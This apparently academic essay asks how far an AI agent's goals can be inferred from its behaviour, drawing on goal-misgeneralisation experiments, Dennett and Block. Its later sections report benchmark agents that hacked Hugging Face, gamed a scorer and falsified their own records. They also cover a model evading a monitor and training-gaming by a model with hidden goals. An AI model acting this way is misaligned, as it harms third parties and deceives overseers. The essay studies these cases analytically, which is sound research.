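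An agent that always takes the shortest path to a square x might care only about x, or it might also get a smaller reward from a square y that lies on some of those paths. Moving the walls can show that y is rewarding too. In another maze, the agent goes to y if that takes at most 4 steps and x is at least 11 steps away, which gives some idea of how much it values each.

If the experimenter can give the agent's actions any effects she likes, she can recover the whole reward. She first finds the best and worst states by comparing pairs. For each pair, she builds an environment in which one action keeps the agent in one state and another takes it to the other, and she sees which it chooses. One environment can hold many pairs, so she can halve the number of candidates each time. For every remaining state, she then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state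 with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α, adjusting α until the agent is indifferent. If the worst state is worth 0 and the best 1, this state is worth 1 − α. For example, suppose a mouse likes cheese best and an empty square least, and is indifferent between a seed and a gamble with a 30% chance of the empty square and a 70% chance of cheese. The seed is then worth 0.7. She can run these searches for all the states at once, so the number of environments she needs grows only in proportion to log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error she will accept.

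This result assumes that the agent acts optimally in every new environment and that its reward stays the same. Amin and Singh think it unrealistic for an experimenter to control an agent's environment so completely, so they also studied one who can only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Given a single maze, the best method they tried misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5 points. Their own method chooses each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) similarly found that, for a class of problems in which the agent also gains from acting somewhat randomly, one can identify the reward from behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

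Amin and Singh's result also assumes a fixed list of states, which limits how finely an experimenter can describe the goal. If the list includes yellow cheese but not white cheese or yellow balls, she can measure the value of yellow cheese as precisely as she likes without finding out whether the mouse wants cheese or yellow things. Arghal and colleagues think the assumptions behind such experiments, which include optimal choice and perfect generalisation to new environments, are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

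### Goals and mistakes

If an agent may choose badly, even a complete record of its choices doesn't determine what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were concerned with humans, whose mistakes are often systematic, but the proof applies to any policy. They divide an agent into a reward R and a *planner* p, a function that turns a reward into a policy and contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward are compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

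Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof is a single step, since one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π. The mouse that runs to the cheese might therefore want anything at all. Here are four of the compatible pairs:

| Planner | Reward | What the mouse is like |
|---|---|---|
| Makes good choices | Positive for cheese | It wants cheese and gets it |
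| Makes the opposite choices | Negative for cheese | It hates cheese and blunders into it every time |
| Ignores the reward | Zero everywhere | It wants nothing and moves by rote |
| Takes the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move it actually makes, 0 for any other | It wants to make exactly these moves |

Watching the mouse for longer can't rule out any of these. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and can predict every move.

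One might hope to dismiss the odder pairs as too complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argued that simplicity doesn't help:

1. From any compatible pair, a program can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward, which takes very little extra code.
2. From the policy, a program can construct the mouse that wants nothing, or the mouse that wants to make exactly these moves, again with very little extra code.
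3. So these two mice are almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair, whatever that is.
4. Reversing both a planner and its reward takes little more than two minus signs, so the mouse that hates cheese is about as simple as the mouse that loves it.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the argument assumes one in which these operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that any reasonable account of a human being is more complicated than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify the extent of every bias, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is less persuasive for a small network in a maze, since "wants cheese and takes the shortest route" might be a short program too, but the program for the mouse that hates cheese would still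 be about as short.

People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. Davidson's principle of charity is one such assumption. An interpreter who assumes the mouse is mostly right about how to get what it wants will reject the idea that it keeps blundering into something it hates. For a trained model, we also know that training favoured policies with high rewards, which gives us reason to expect competence in familiar mazes. But in an unfamiliar maze, a mouse that walks away from the cheese may want something else or may be lost.

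### The coin, the cheese and the gem

Langosco and colleagues gave trained networks choices of this kind, in what they describe as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. They used reinforcement learning to train each network to play a simple video game, with computer-generated levels, from the pixels on the screen.

In CoinRun, the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. In the test levels, it was in a random reachable place. The agent still dealt competently with the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. The agent missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have if it couldn't see it, so it wasn't completely indifferent to the coin.

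"Go right" and "go to the wall" both fit this behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and each time carried on to the right. Training also produced a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come and helps to adjust the agent's moves. Its estimate was highest just before the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. The agent's moves thus suggested that the goal was to go right, while the critic's estimates suggested that it was to reach the wall rather than the coin.

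In the first maze experiment, the agent kept seeking the corner after the cheese had moved. The cheese's fixed position during training only partly explains this. When Langosco and colleagues scattered the cheese over a region around the corner during training, the agent did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but it still relied on location until the region was quite large.

The second maze experiment removed location as a clue, because the yellow line could be anywhere in the training mazes. When the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem. "Reach the yellow thing" therefore predicts its choices much better than "reach the line". But yellow and red differ in brightness as well as hue, and this test doesn't show which the agent was following. The result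 also doesn't show by itself that anything went wrong. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation only if the agent was *meant* to collect lines.

In another game, the candidate goals were already distinguishable in training. Opening a chest earned the agent points and used up a key, and there were twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues then reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were now useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys at the top of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

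Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell an agent with the wrong goal from one that is just incompetent. They compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were heading to one of the possible goals with how probable it would be under an arbitrary policy. In a small grid, a path to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, the same as a path to its new location. For an agent that had memorised one route and was lost anywhere else, the probability was 0.07. The calculation requires a list of possible goals, which in the grid was every open square, and they say it soon becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

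### Keys without doors

These networks had each learned to play one kind of game. A language model's training text describes many goals, and a user can give the model a new one in a sentence, so an experimenter has less idea of what else might be influencing it. Arghal and colleagues studied this with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which had to reach a goal square in a grid written out as text. In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model first had to collect a key, which it did every time before reaching the goal. This fits the hypothesis that the model wanted the key only to open the door, but it also fits the hypothesis that the model tends to pick up keys.

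In a version without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts. It made few bad moves in this version, but 75% of them took it towards the key. In another version, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key on it. The model collected the key 67% of the time. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in a matching grid without a key (71% against 76%).

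"Reach the goal square" is therefore a good but incomplete description of what the model did. It isn't clear that the model also had a goal of collecting keys. The prompt explained what keys and doors were, so the model may have taken the mention of a key as a hint about how to solve the puzzle. One could check this by telling the model that the key does nothing, or by replacing the key with an equally conspicuous object that has no obvious use.

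### When the goal is known

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Bellot, Richens and Everitt show that we may be unable to predict what an AI system will do even if we know its goal, because the system may have beliefs about unfamiliar situations that its past behaviour doesn't reveal.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Its goal is for patients to do well (Y = 1). The outcome also depends on blood pressure, Z, which is either 0 or 1, and on unrecorded traits. There are five equally common types of patient. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment goes with each combination of blood pressure and outcome. It must now treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1. The table shows two models of the world that the AI might have learned. Each pair of numbers gives the outcomes under treatments 0 and 1,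 in that order.

| Type of patient | Z in training | Outcomes in training (both models) | Outcomes with Z fixed at 1, first model | Outcomes with Z fixed at 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Share who do well | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

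The two models make the same predictions about everything that happened in training, where treatment 1 was better on average. They differ on patients of types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure was never 1 in training. With the second drug, an AI with the first model would choose treatment 1, because it expects 80% of patients to do well on treatment 1 and 20% on treatment 0. An AI with the second model would choose treatment 0, because it expects 80% to do well on treatment 0 and 40% on treatment 1. So even though we know what the AI wants and everything it has done, we can't tell which treatment it will choose.

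Sometimes one can at least rule out a decision. An observer can be sure that the AI won't choose d\* if there is some other decision d that looks better to it under every model compatible with its training. In symbols, the condition is

min over M̂ ∈ 𝕄 of ( E_M̂[Y | do(σ, d), c] − E_M̂[Y | do(σ, d\*), c] ) > 0.

𝕄 is the set of compatible models, σ is the change in the environment (here, fixing Z), and c is whatever the AI knows about the patient. E_M̂ is the average outcome the AI expects if its model is M̂, and "do" marks something that someone sets rather than just observes. The condition assumes that the AI picks the decision with the best expected outcome.

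Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can check this condition from training data. If the change fixes Z at a value z and the AI knows nothing else about the patient, it becomes

P_d(z, Y = 1) > P_d\*(z, Y = 1) + 1 − P_d\*(z).

P_d(z, Y = 1) is the share of patients in training who had Z = z and did well when they received treatment d. The left side is the worst case for d, in which every patient whose Z was not z in training would do badly after the change. The right side is the best case for d\*, in which all such patients would do well. In the example, the worst case for treatment 1 is 0.4 and the best case for treatment 0 is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the observer can't rule out treatment 0. The worst case for treatment 0 is 0.2 and the best case for treatment 1 is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, so she can't rule out treatment 1 either.

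She could have done so if more of the training patients had resembled the new ones. Suppose that 90% of them had Z = 1, and that the share of all patients who both had Z = 1 and did well was 0.8 with treatment 1 and 0.2 with treatment 0. The worst case for treatment 1 would be 0.8 and the best case for treatment 0 would be 0.3, so the AI would certainly not choose treatment 0. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI knows that something about blood pressure will be different at a new hospital, but not what, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice it could make there.

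All of this assumes that the AI is trying to maximise Y. If it has learned to pursue a related measure Y\* instead, and we know nothing about how Y\* relates to Y, we can't rule out any decision. Even if we know that Y\* is 1 in at least 90% of the cases where Y is 1, the bounds are looser than they would be if the AI were maximising Y.

A surprising choice can therefore have more than one explanation. If we know a mouse wants cheese and it stops at a pool with cheese on the far side, it may believe that it can't swim. An observer who was less sure that the mouse wanted cheese might instead conclude that it had wanted the corner all along.

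### More varied tests

A behaviourist could reply that this only shows we need better tests. Mazes with moved or recoloured cheese would tell the three maze goals apart. If two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, perhaps there is nothing left to disagree about, as with a price given in dollars or in cents. Several of the formal results support this reply. Amin and Singh's experimenter succeeds by varying the environment, and Bellot and colleagues prove that observing an AI in several environments can narrow the range of choices it might make in a new one.

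More variety during training also helps, but by changing what the model learns. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin much more reliably if just 2% of the training levels had coins in random places. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere. A later version of the cheese task, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, lets experimenters set the probability that the cheese will be somewhere random instead of in its usual corner. Retraining in this way produces a new model that is more likely to have the intended goal, but the developer would still have to test it.

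Varied tests can decide between two goals if someone has thought of both, can build a situation where they would lead to different behaviour, and has good reason to think the model is competent there. But no finite number of tests can exclude every alternative. A mouse that has passed tests in a thousand mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares may want cheese, or it may want cheese in mazes up to that size and the corner in larger ones. A network that learned from small mazes might well behave the second way in large ones, even though that goal sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is a more basic limit, because it applies even after all possible tests. To rule out the possibility that the mouse hates cheese and always blunders into it, the behaviourist has to assume that the mouse is reasonably good at getting what it wants.

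Tests can also rule out every proposed goal. Mini and colleagues studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always in the top-right 5 by 5 squares of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others. A behaviourist could look for a rule about which mazes lead to which choice. Such a rule might predict well, but neither "it wants the cheese" nor "it wants the corner" would adequately summarise it.

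## When a coarse description of a goal is good enough

Someone who wants to catch a mouse can bait a trap with cheese without knowing whether the mouse would prefer a seed, how far it would walk for the cheese or whether it would eat it on the spot. The description "it wants cheese" leaves these questions open but is good enough for baiting a trap. Someone training the same mouse to fetch cheese would need to know more, beginning with whether it eats what it finds. No set of tests can rule out every alternative to a description, so it is useful to know which alternatives one can ignore for a given purpose.

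### Grain and refinement

To make the idea of grain exact, take any two outcomes that an agent could choose between. A goal description may settle the choice, by implying that the agent would take the first, take the second or be equally happy with either, or it may leave the choice open. One description has a finer grain than another if it settles every choice that the other settles and at least one more. It is a *refinement* if it also settles the shared choices in the same way. If D(x, y) is what description D implies about a choice between x and y, then D′ refines D when

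D′(x, y) = D(x, y) wherever D(x, y) is not open,

and D′ settles at least one choice that D leaves open.

Here are four descriptions of a mouse that has just run to a piece of cheese:

| Choice | "It wants cheese" | "Any cheese will do" | "It wants cheese, this piece most of all" | "It wants only this piece" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This piece or nothing | this piece | this piece | this piece | this piece |
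| This piece or another piece | open | either | this piece | this piece |
| Another piece or nothing | another piece | another piece | another piece | either |

"Any cheese will do" and "this piece most of all" both refine "it wants cheese", although they contradict each other. "It wants only this piece" is not a refinement, because it implies a different choice from "it wants cheese" when the mouse can have either another piece or nothing. "Any cheese will do" is a definite claim, even if it sounds vague. One could refute it by watching the mouse repeatedly pass over one piece to get to another.

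Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants any cheese, only mozzarella, or only one brand of mozzarella, and whether it would wait for it. They also ask whether it wants the cheese because it is hungry or to stop anyone else from eating, and whether a legal right to some cheese would count as obtaining it. They think definitions precise enough to answer such questions would be highly impractical and might not work outside toy examples.

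They also ask whether wanting cheese with olives, but not cheese on its own, is an instance of wanting cheese. By the definition above, whether a more detailed goal refines a description or refutes it depends on which situations the description is meant to cover. If "it wants cheese" was meant to cover plain cheese, a mouse that insists on olives is a counterexample. If it was meant to cover only a house where all the cheese comes with olives, "it wants cheese with olives" is a refinement.

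### Coarse but true, precise but false

Adding detail to a description never makes it more likely to be true. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that a mouse wants cheese. She might be only 60% sure that it wants cheese and likes this piece most, and she can't be more than 90% sure, because the coarse description is true whenever the detailed one is. If she decides too early that the mouse wants only this piece, she will expect it to give up when someone takes the piece away, but it may head for the next one.

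Dennett (1981) argued in *True Believers* that coarseness is one of the strengths of the intentional stance. If we treat a stock trader as a rational agent, we can't predict exactly what he will buy and sell, but we may be justified in feeling very confident that he won't buy shares in utilities today. Because such predictions ignore the details of how things happen, we can chain them together. Dennett imagined someone overhearing a woman on the telephone with her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The listener can predict that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian who predicted everything from physics would have to calculate, among much else, how the car slowed down at a junction five miles away.

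Language can make a desire seem more precise than it is. Dennett pointed out that people often can't say what they want without saying something more specific than they meant. His absurd extreme was a customer who orders baked beans and is asked how many. This is a reason for caution about what language models write about their own goals. A model asked "What are you trying to do?" has to produce a sentence, which may be much more specific than anything that guides the model's behaviour.

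Beliefs raise the same difficulty. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives the example of someone who realises at the office that he has forgotten his keycard and says he left it at home. He might believe that it is on the bed, in the bedroom, in a cupboard, on some flat surface or in his coat pocket. All of these beliefs would lead to the same prediction in the situations that matter to his colleagues, who only need to know that he can't open the door. There may be no deeper truth about which of them he holds. But if he asks his flatmate to bring the card, "at home" is no longer enough, because she needs to know where to look. He may have to form a more specific belief to tell her.

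### A criterion

None of these authors proposes the following criterion, which is a synthesis of their points:

*A coarse description of a goal is adequate, for a given purpose and range of situations, when every refinement of it that is still compatible with the evidence predicts the same relevant choices there.*

"Relevant" means relevant to the purpose. If the mouse might take either of two routes to the cheese, the refinements can differ about the route, but that difference doesn't matter to someone who wants to know where the mouse will end up. The criterion resembles Bellot and colleagues' condition for ruling out a decision, because both require agreement among all the possibilities consistent with the evidence.

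To judge whether a coarse description of a goal is good enough, we have to limit which refinements of it count as possible. If we admit contrived ones such as "it wants cheese until next Tuesday and the corner from then on", no description will ever be adequate for a situation that hasn't happened yet. The evidence therefore has to include background knowledge about how similar systems were built and how they have behaved in new situations. We have plenty of this knowledge for animals but much less for learned models, so people can reasonably disagree about which refinements to take seriously.

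How precisely a language model's goal must be described can depend on what the description is for. Some chatbots flatter their users, which may encourage delusions in vulnerable people. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that developers can measure flattery from behaviour and reduce it through ordinary training, without deciding whether the model intends to deceive anyone. But a model that deceives people strategically might behave well whenever it thinks it is being measured, so developers would need to know more about what it is doing and why.

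In another of the paper's examples, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications. They rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to write more critically about applicants it was meant to disfavour. It may have been planning to hide its bias from the monitor, or it may just have acquired a reflex to describe some nationalities more harshly. A bank that wants to stop the unfair decisions can act without knowing which. If the bank wants to keep the model and install a stricter monitor, the difference matters, because a model that plans might look for another way around. According to the paper, this model probably has only a reflex, because its training was so narrow. The paper recommends testing such cases by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behaviour adapts.

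### An example with numbers

Suppose that the mouse will work in mazes of three kinds, and that its observer has seen it only in the first:

| Maze | Share | Mouse that seeks cheese | Mouse that seeks yellow things | Mouse that seeks the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow cheese in the corner | 97% | corner | corner | corner |
| Yellow cheese elsewhere | 2% | cheese | cheese | corner |
| White cheese in the corner, yellow toy elsewhere | 1% | corner | toy | corner |

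The evidence supports only the description "when yellow cheese lies in the corner, the mouse goes there", which is true whether the mouse seeks cheese, the corner or yellow things. These three goals lead to the same behaviour in 97% of mazes, so the description is good enough for those mazes. But people tend to shorten it to "it goes for the cheese" and apply it everywhere. The shorter description will be wrong in 2% of mazes if the mouse really seeks the corner, and in 1% if it really seeks yellow things.

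By the strict criterion, then, nobody who has seen only the first kind of maze knows enough to predict the mouse in all three. Most users can tolerate a few mistakes, though, and they might ask instead how much the mistakes would cost. For each goal that the mouse might really have,

expected cost = Σ (share of mazes) × (cost of a wrong prediction there),

where the sum covers the kinds of maze in which "it goes for the cheese" is wrong. Suppose first that every wrong prediction costs 1, and that the user can accept a total cost of 50 in 1,000 mazes. Then suppose that the mouse is a robot, that the toy lies at the top of a staircase, and that a robot which chases it falls and breaks, at a cost of 100:

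| What the mouse really seeks | Wrong predictions in 1,000 mazes | Cost if every mistake costs 1 | Cost if chasing the toy costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yellow things | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| The corner | 20 | 20 | 20 |

At first, "it goes for the cheese" is good enough whichever goal the mouse has, and seeking the corner is the more troublesome of the possible goals. With the staircase, the description is no longer good enough, although it is wrong exactly as often as before. Even if a user thinks there is only a 5% chance that the mouse seeks yellow things, her expected loss from that possibility alone is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, which is the most she can accept.

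The calculation also suggests that the user would do better to test the mouse with white cheese in the corner and a yellow toy somewhere safe than to move the cheese. Moving the cheese would reveal whether the mouse seeks the corner, but that question is worth at most 20. If the mouse is competent and keeps choosing the white cheese over the toy, she can rule out yellow-seeking and go back to saying "it goes for the cheese", with a worst case of 20. If she can't run any tests and has to use one description everywhere, "cheese" is still the best of the three, because it would be wrong at most 20 times in 1,000, while "yellow things" or "the corner" could each be wrong 30 times.

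### How an adequate description stops being adequate

The figures of 97%, 2% and 1% describe the mazes rather than the mouse. If its owners move a corner-seeking mouse to a warehouse where the cheese is away from the corner 60% of the time, "it goes for the cheese" will be wrong in 60% of cases instead of 2%, even if nothing inside the mouse changes. The coin and cheese experiments of Langosco and colleagues similarly produced their failures by moving an object that had stayed in one place during training.

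An agent can also get better at finding what it wants. Suppose that a mouse seeks yellow things, that it prefers the brightest yellow it can find, and that a toy is brighter than any cheese. Each room in a building has a 1% chance of containing a toy. A mouse that can only look into one room will find a toy 1% of the time. If it can search n rooms before it chooses, the chance of finding at least one toy is

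1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 63% for 100 rooms and over 99% for 500. The mouse's goal is the same in each case, and so is the proportion of rooms with toys. The stronger searcher just finds the exceptional cases much more often, because the exceptional cases are what it likes best. A description that was adequate for a weak agent may therefore fail for a more capable one with the same goal.

An agent that can alter its surroundings can create rare situations instead of searching for them. If the mouse gets some yellow paint, the 1% figure is no longer useful, because it only measured how often toys turned up by themselves. For such an agent, the criterion has to cover every situation the agent could bring about, however rarely it would occur otherwise. This is the normal case for many AI agents, since they can write files, run programs and send messages.

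### When there is nothing finer to find

Sometimes several refinements remain because no fact about the system favours any of them. Dennett's example was a thermostat, which has no concept of heat or of a boiler. We might credit it with half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and with a desire for the room to be warmer. Dennett suggested replacing the words in these descriptions with letters, so that the thermostat believes that the A is too F, and that if it wants the A to be more F it should do K. The same mechanism could control the amount of water in a tank or the speed of a train if it had a different sensor and switch.

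It would be pointless to ask whether this thermostat wants the air to be warm or the people to be comfortable, because nothing in its mechanism could make one answer better than the other. "It keeps the room at 70 degrees" is an adequate description for anyone living in the house. Someone who wants to know what will happen if a lamp stands next to the sensor should look at the wiring instead of attributing a more precise desire to the thermostat.

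Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses the fuel, finds the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the draught-proofing. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything except keeping a room warm, and so reduces the number of ways to interpret its states. Eventually only one interpretation is practical, although Dennett held that others always remain possible in principle. On this view, the more richly a system is connected to the world, the more precise a goal it makes sense to look for.

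*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a different test of whether a goal adds anything. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sensations. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, but saying that the animal wants food brings them together. A simple thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, so the wiring diagram already covers every case, and the goal is at most a convenient summary.

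The maze networks are somewhere between a thermostat and a real mouse. They respond to whole images and can find their way through mazes they have never seen, so it makes sense to ask whether one of them seeks cheese or corners. But if all a network ever does with cheese is reach it, Rajcic and Søgaard's question of whether the mouse would rather eat the cheese or merely own it probably has no answer, not even a hidden one that better tools might reveal.

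Dennett thought that even for people, there is sometimes no fact about exactly what someone believes or wants, for example when they are deceiving themselves. But he also thought we need not worry in practice about radically different interpretations of the same person that are equally successful.

### The answers or the scorer?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July. According to the summary in iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*, the models had wanted to obtain the solutions to the tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* also said they broke in to steal solutions. A Hugging Face technical report, quoted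 in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), gave evidence for this, stating that the only customer assets the intruders had accessed were challenge solutions in five datasets.

A month later, two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, attributed a different motive to the agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to get the answer keys.

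Their main reason was that the agents already had the answers. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into the target program. The agents were sharing discoveries on an unauthorised message board, and within hours they knew how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and inferred that the scorer would also check the record of their actions and fail them if they had obtained the flag in an unintended way. Many believed that the intended way was impossible for their tasks, as the benchmark's designers estimate it is for 30 to 40% of tasks, so a stolen flag would have seemed useless. The agents hoped that records of other attempts at ExploitGym would show them how to get an illegitimate answer accepted. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI ran no such check on the agents' actions,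 and they could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had.

The coarse description "they were trying to pass without solving the tasks as intended" is true on both accounts. The more specific descriptions, "they wanted the answers" and "they wanted to know how the scorer worked", predict different behaviour from agents that already have the answers. These agents kept going after they had the answers, which is good evidence that they wanted to know how the scorer worked, because agents that wanted only the answers would have had no reason to continue. The list of accessed datasets is weaker evidence that they wanted the answers, because agents looking for clues about scoring might well have opened the same files.

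"The agents" is itself a coarse term, since about 700 of them took part, and a claim about the group's main motive can be true without being true of each member. Most were generally inclined to help their "peers". One agent that coordinated much of the earlier work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs it had to attack, so that the group could replace those programs with easier ones. It seems to have lost interest when other agents found no connection, although the record of its activity ends soon afterwards.

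The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and they worry that these gave too charitable a picture of the reasoning in the transcripts. They found that some of the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of their own records. These problems most affect the quoted statements of motive. The argument based on the answers those agents already had is less vulnerable, because it depends on what they had achieved as well as on the reasons they wrote down.

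For Hugging Face's security staff, the coarse description was probably adequate, since they had to shut the agents out whichever account was right. It isn't adequate for someone designing the next benchmark. Better protection for the answer keys might stop agents that want answers, but it wouldn't have removed the motive Wijk and colleagues describe. Dropping the impossible tasks or telling the agents truthfully how the scoring worked might have removed it.

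A developer who wants to know whether such agents would also deceive people needs a still finer description. Many of the agents looked for ways to tamper with the records of what they had done. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents always said they were trying to trick the automated scorer, never humans. But if the agents didn't expect a human to read the records, "fool the automated scorer" and "fool whoever is checking" would have led to the same behaviour. To tell these two goals apart, an experimenter would have to observe similar agents that believe a person will check their work.

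## What it takes for a model to represent a goal

Philosophers have imagined pairs of systems that behave alike in every possible test but work so differently inside that it seems wrong to describe them the same way. The best-known example is from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which considers the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything anyone might say to it, and describes a machine that can do so without thinking.

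Block imagined a machine whose programmers have stored every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side talks sensibly throughout. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and types the next line. It would pass any test that lasted an hour, but it only looks things up. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he called *psychologism*.

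The argument only requires that this machine is possible in principle. Nobody could build it, because even if the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks at each of 20 turns, the table would need about 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ entries. The argument doesn't imply that a mind must work like a human one. Block imagined Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose psychological mechanisms are quite unlike ours, and he thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

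A table could also control our mouse by listing every possible maze with the best next move towards the cheese. This mouse would get the same score for goal-directedness as one that worked out its route. But if its owner wanted it to fetch seeds instead, she would have to rewrite entries throughout the table, because no single part of it stands for cheese and guides the mouse. A real network can't be such a table if it is far too small to store all the mazes it can solve. Even then, it might not contain anything we should call a goal.

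### Good behaviour for other reasons

A more practical reason to look inside a model is that different combinations of beliefs and desires can produce the same behaviour. Block recounts an argument by Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach that no desire has its own characteristic behaviour, because what someone does depends on all her beliefs and desires together. Someone who wants an ice cream cone will take the one in front of her only if she recognises it, and not if she thinks it is a joke cone full of axle grease. She may also refuse it because she doesn't want to owe anyone a favour. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want cheese, or it may want something else and expect to get it by running there.

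Ngo and colleagues describe how this could happen during training. Suppose a model has picked up a goal that its developers don't want, and knows that they are training it. If it cares only about the immediate result of each action, it will act on that goal and get a low reward, and training will change the goal. If it cares about the distant future, it has two reasons to behave well. The developers will be more likely to trust and release it, and training will be less likely to alter its goal, since training reinforces whatever led to a high reward. The model would stop behaving well once doing so no longer served its goal.

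Unlike Block's machine, this model would eventually behave differently from the one its developers wanted. A record of what it would do in every situation would reveal the difference. But developers don't have such a record, and they don't want to release the model to find out how it would behave.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives another reason, which concerns language models. An economist can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by offering her a dollar if the one she picks happens. A language model can't collect the dollar, and may not care about money. The paper also notes that these models did little except produce text, though that is less true of the agents people now build from them. Researchers still have an advantage over anyone studying a person, because they can read every activation, change any of them,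 and start again with the model in exactly the same state.

### The queen that comes out early

Dennett described a conversation that seems to show that a program can have a goal without explicitly representing it. The designer of a chess program criticised a rival program by saying that it thought it should get its queen out early. This was useful to know, because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program contained many explicit representations, but none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The tendency emerged from everything else the program did.

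Suppose the program prefers positions in which its pieces can reach many squares. It will then bring its queen out, because the queen can usually reach more squares than any other piece. The designer's remark correctly describes this pattern, and on Dennett's view that may be enough to make it true that the program prefers to bring its queen out.

However, we can't predict from the remark what the program would do if the rules changed. If queens could move only one square at a time, a program that gave weight to mobility would probably leave its queen at home, but a program with an explicit instruction to bring the queen out would still do so. Nor can a programmer work out from the remark what to edit. She could stop the program from bringing its queen out by giving mobility less weight, but this would also change how it used its rooks and bishops. Attributing a goal to a system can therefore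 be useful and, for an interpretationist, true, without identifying anything inside it. That the system *represents* the goal is a stronger claim, and needs more evidence.

### Two definitions

A model has an *internally represented goal* if some state inside it stands for an outcome, and the model uses that state to select behaviour that it predicts will bring the outcome about. Researchers disagree about how explicit this process has to be. Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition requires a search guided by an explicit criterion, while Ngo and colleagues require only that the policy consistently choose by predicting outcomes.

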